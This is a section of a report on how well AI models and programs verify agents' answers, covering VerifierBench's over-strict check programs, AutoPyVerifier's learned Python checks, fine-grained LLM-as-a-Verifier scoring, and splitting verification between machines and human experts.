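All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Many of the verifiers that missed errors in GPT-4's answers had the opposite fault. A model reading an answer may accept it because nothing looks wrong, but a program accepts it only if it meets every condition written into the program. These programs included conditions that the tasks didn't contain.

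In one task, an agent had to handle a customer's credit-card request. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed. The check rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shopping task, a check identified office items using a list of keywords that omitted headphones.

The models could test their programs before submitting them, but the tests often repeated the programs' assumptions. The researchers examined 16 faulty programs closely. In eight, the model had added an unnecessary condition and tested only solutions that met it. The model submitted the other eight without any test in which the program accepted a complete valid solution.

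Most false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs did this. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the rest wrongly rejected about 3% of valid solutions. Running each program on one solution known to be valid would expose most of the bad programs. The researchers recommend this test, along with trying other permitted solutions, but they haven't measured how much it helps.

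These programs look good if the only goal is to avoid wrong answers. If an agent is right 80% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's rates imply that 98% of the accepted answers would be right, though real errors may be harder to catch than the constructed ones. But if a program rejects everything, the agent can't get an answer accepted by trying again. Developers who use such programs to choose training examples will also discard valid ways of doing a task.

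More reasoning didn't solve the problem. On tasks that involved calling software functions, it led GPT-6 Astra's programs to accept 63 more valid cases but also 128 more invalid ones. The agent software made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score, 66.2, when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

### Learning checks from labelled answers

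A developer who already has some answers marked right or wrong can use them to improve the checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, automate this. A language model writes several small sets of checks in Python, and the system runs them on the labelled answers. The model then sees examples of wrong answers that passed and right ones that failed, diagnoses the faults and proposes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the search returns the set that best matches the labels. It decides which set to revise next by

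priority = F1 + α√(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β × (number of checks) + γ × B

Here T is the number of revisions so far and t is the number made to this set, so the second term favours sets that have been revised few times. B is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The B term counts against a set that rejects every answer, the most common failure in *VerifierBench*.

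The final sets contained only one to six checks. In the best case, the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks for ComplexFuncBench, a test of calling functions in sequence, rose from 30.1 to 85.1 on answers written by GPT-4.1. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the best of up to 27 search settings and measured it on the same labelled answers that had guided the search, so part of the gain may come from fitting that sample.

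They also applied the finished checks to answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's checks for ComplexFuncBench then scored 49.7, the same as its first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks for the same test did better, scoring 74.3, down from 96.4 on the original answers. Both sets of answers were to the same questions, so these results don't show how the checks would do on new questions.

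Some of the checks also depend on a language model more than they appear to. Before the Python code runs, a language model reads the problem and the answer and fills in the fields the code needs. In the best set of checks for AIME, a mathematics competition, one check compares the final answer with a field called "reference_answer". If a model fills in that field without knowing the true answer, the comparison is only as reliable as the model's own solution.

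When GPT-4.1 could run the learned checks on its drafts, its accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. IFBench sets explicit requirements for an answer, which short programs can check well. On the other three tests, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 6.6 points. The largest of these gains, on AIME, amounts to four more problems out of 60.

### Finer scores from a model's own judgement

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* needs neither labelled answers nor a program to run. Its verdict is still a model's impression, but it uses the average score described earlier instead of the most likely one. The researchers tested it on Terminal-Bench V2, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Given a successful attempt and a failed one, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the successful one higher 73.1% of the time at the coarsest setting and 77.5% with 20 score levels. Averaging separate scores for three criteria gave 78.3%.

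The gain comes from breaking ties, as one example shows. Two agents had rewritten a slow database query, but only one had confirmed that the new query returned the same results on the real database. In 100 comparisons, a standard judge using a five-point scale scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With the finer scores, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the faulty one 23 times. Breaking the standard judge's ties at random would have favoured the correct attempt only about 56 times in total. But the standard judge never scored the faulty attempt higher, and a tie could have prompted someone to run the comparison on the real database.

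The method is meant for choosing among several attempts. With five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task, it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have given 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, a quarter of the possible gain to 84.4%. On medical record tasks, success rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

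All five attempts failed in 7.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and the method submitted one of them anyway. Repeating the scoring reduces random variation but not the model's consistent bias, so the method can't replace an outside check of whether an answer is safe to use.

### Dividing the work between machines and experts

Yin proposes that models translate a problem into a checkable form, programs determine whether the answer passes, and people decide what the programs should check. A person might spend an hour approving tests and then run them on thousands of answers, which is a better use of limited time than reading a few dozen fluent explanations.

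Machines can do most of the checking when the requirement is explicit, as with calculations, file formats, whether a quotation appears in its source, code with thorough tests, and formal proofs of theorems that are easy to state. People still have to make sure that the tests match the request, that the check accepts a known right answer and rejects a known wrong one, and that a test that didn't run doesn't count as a pass. They should not rely on the model under test to explain what the task was.

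Some answers are definitely right or wrong, but only an expert can tell which. First Proof (2026), the project whose problems OpenAI attempted in February, tested five AI systems in October on ten unpublished research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for $36 in total, and a system that combined several models solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the solutions, which took more than a day of expert time per solution. They didn't know which system had written each solution, and in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) they scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

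Formal proof can reduce this work, because experts then have to read the definitions and the theorem but not every step. The Yang–Mills review showed that it doesn't eliminate the work. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide the building of formal libraries (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

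There is currently no easy way to check other answers, such as forecasts, business strategies, estimates of a research proposal's value, and claims that a review has left out nothing important. Asking a panel of models adds little because their errors overlap so much. When a mistake would have serious consequences, Yin recommends checking whatever facts can be checked, having a person review the rest, and labelling the remaining risk.

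A simple rule can help people decide which answers to check. In a small test with fictional patients, Yin used a program that flagged confident diagnoses when the record lacked the information to support them. After calibration, it found all three such cases with no false alarms, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. The program could detect that laboratory tests had not been done, but not whether a diagnosis was right.
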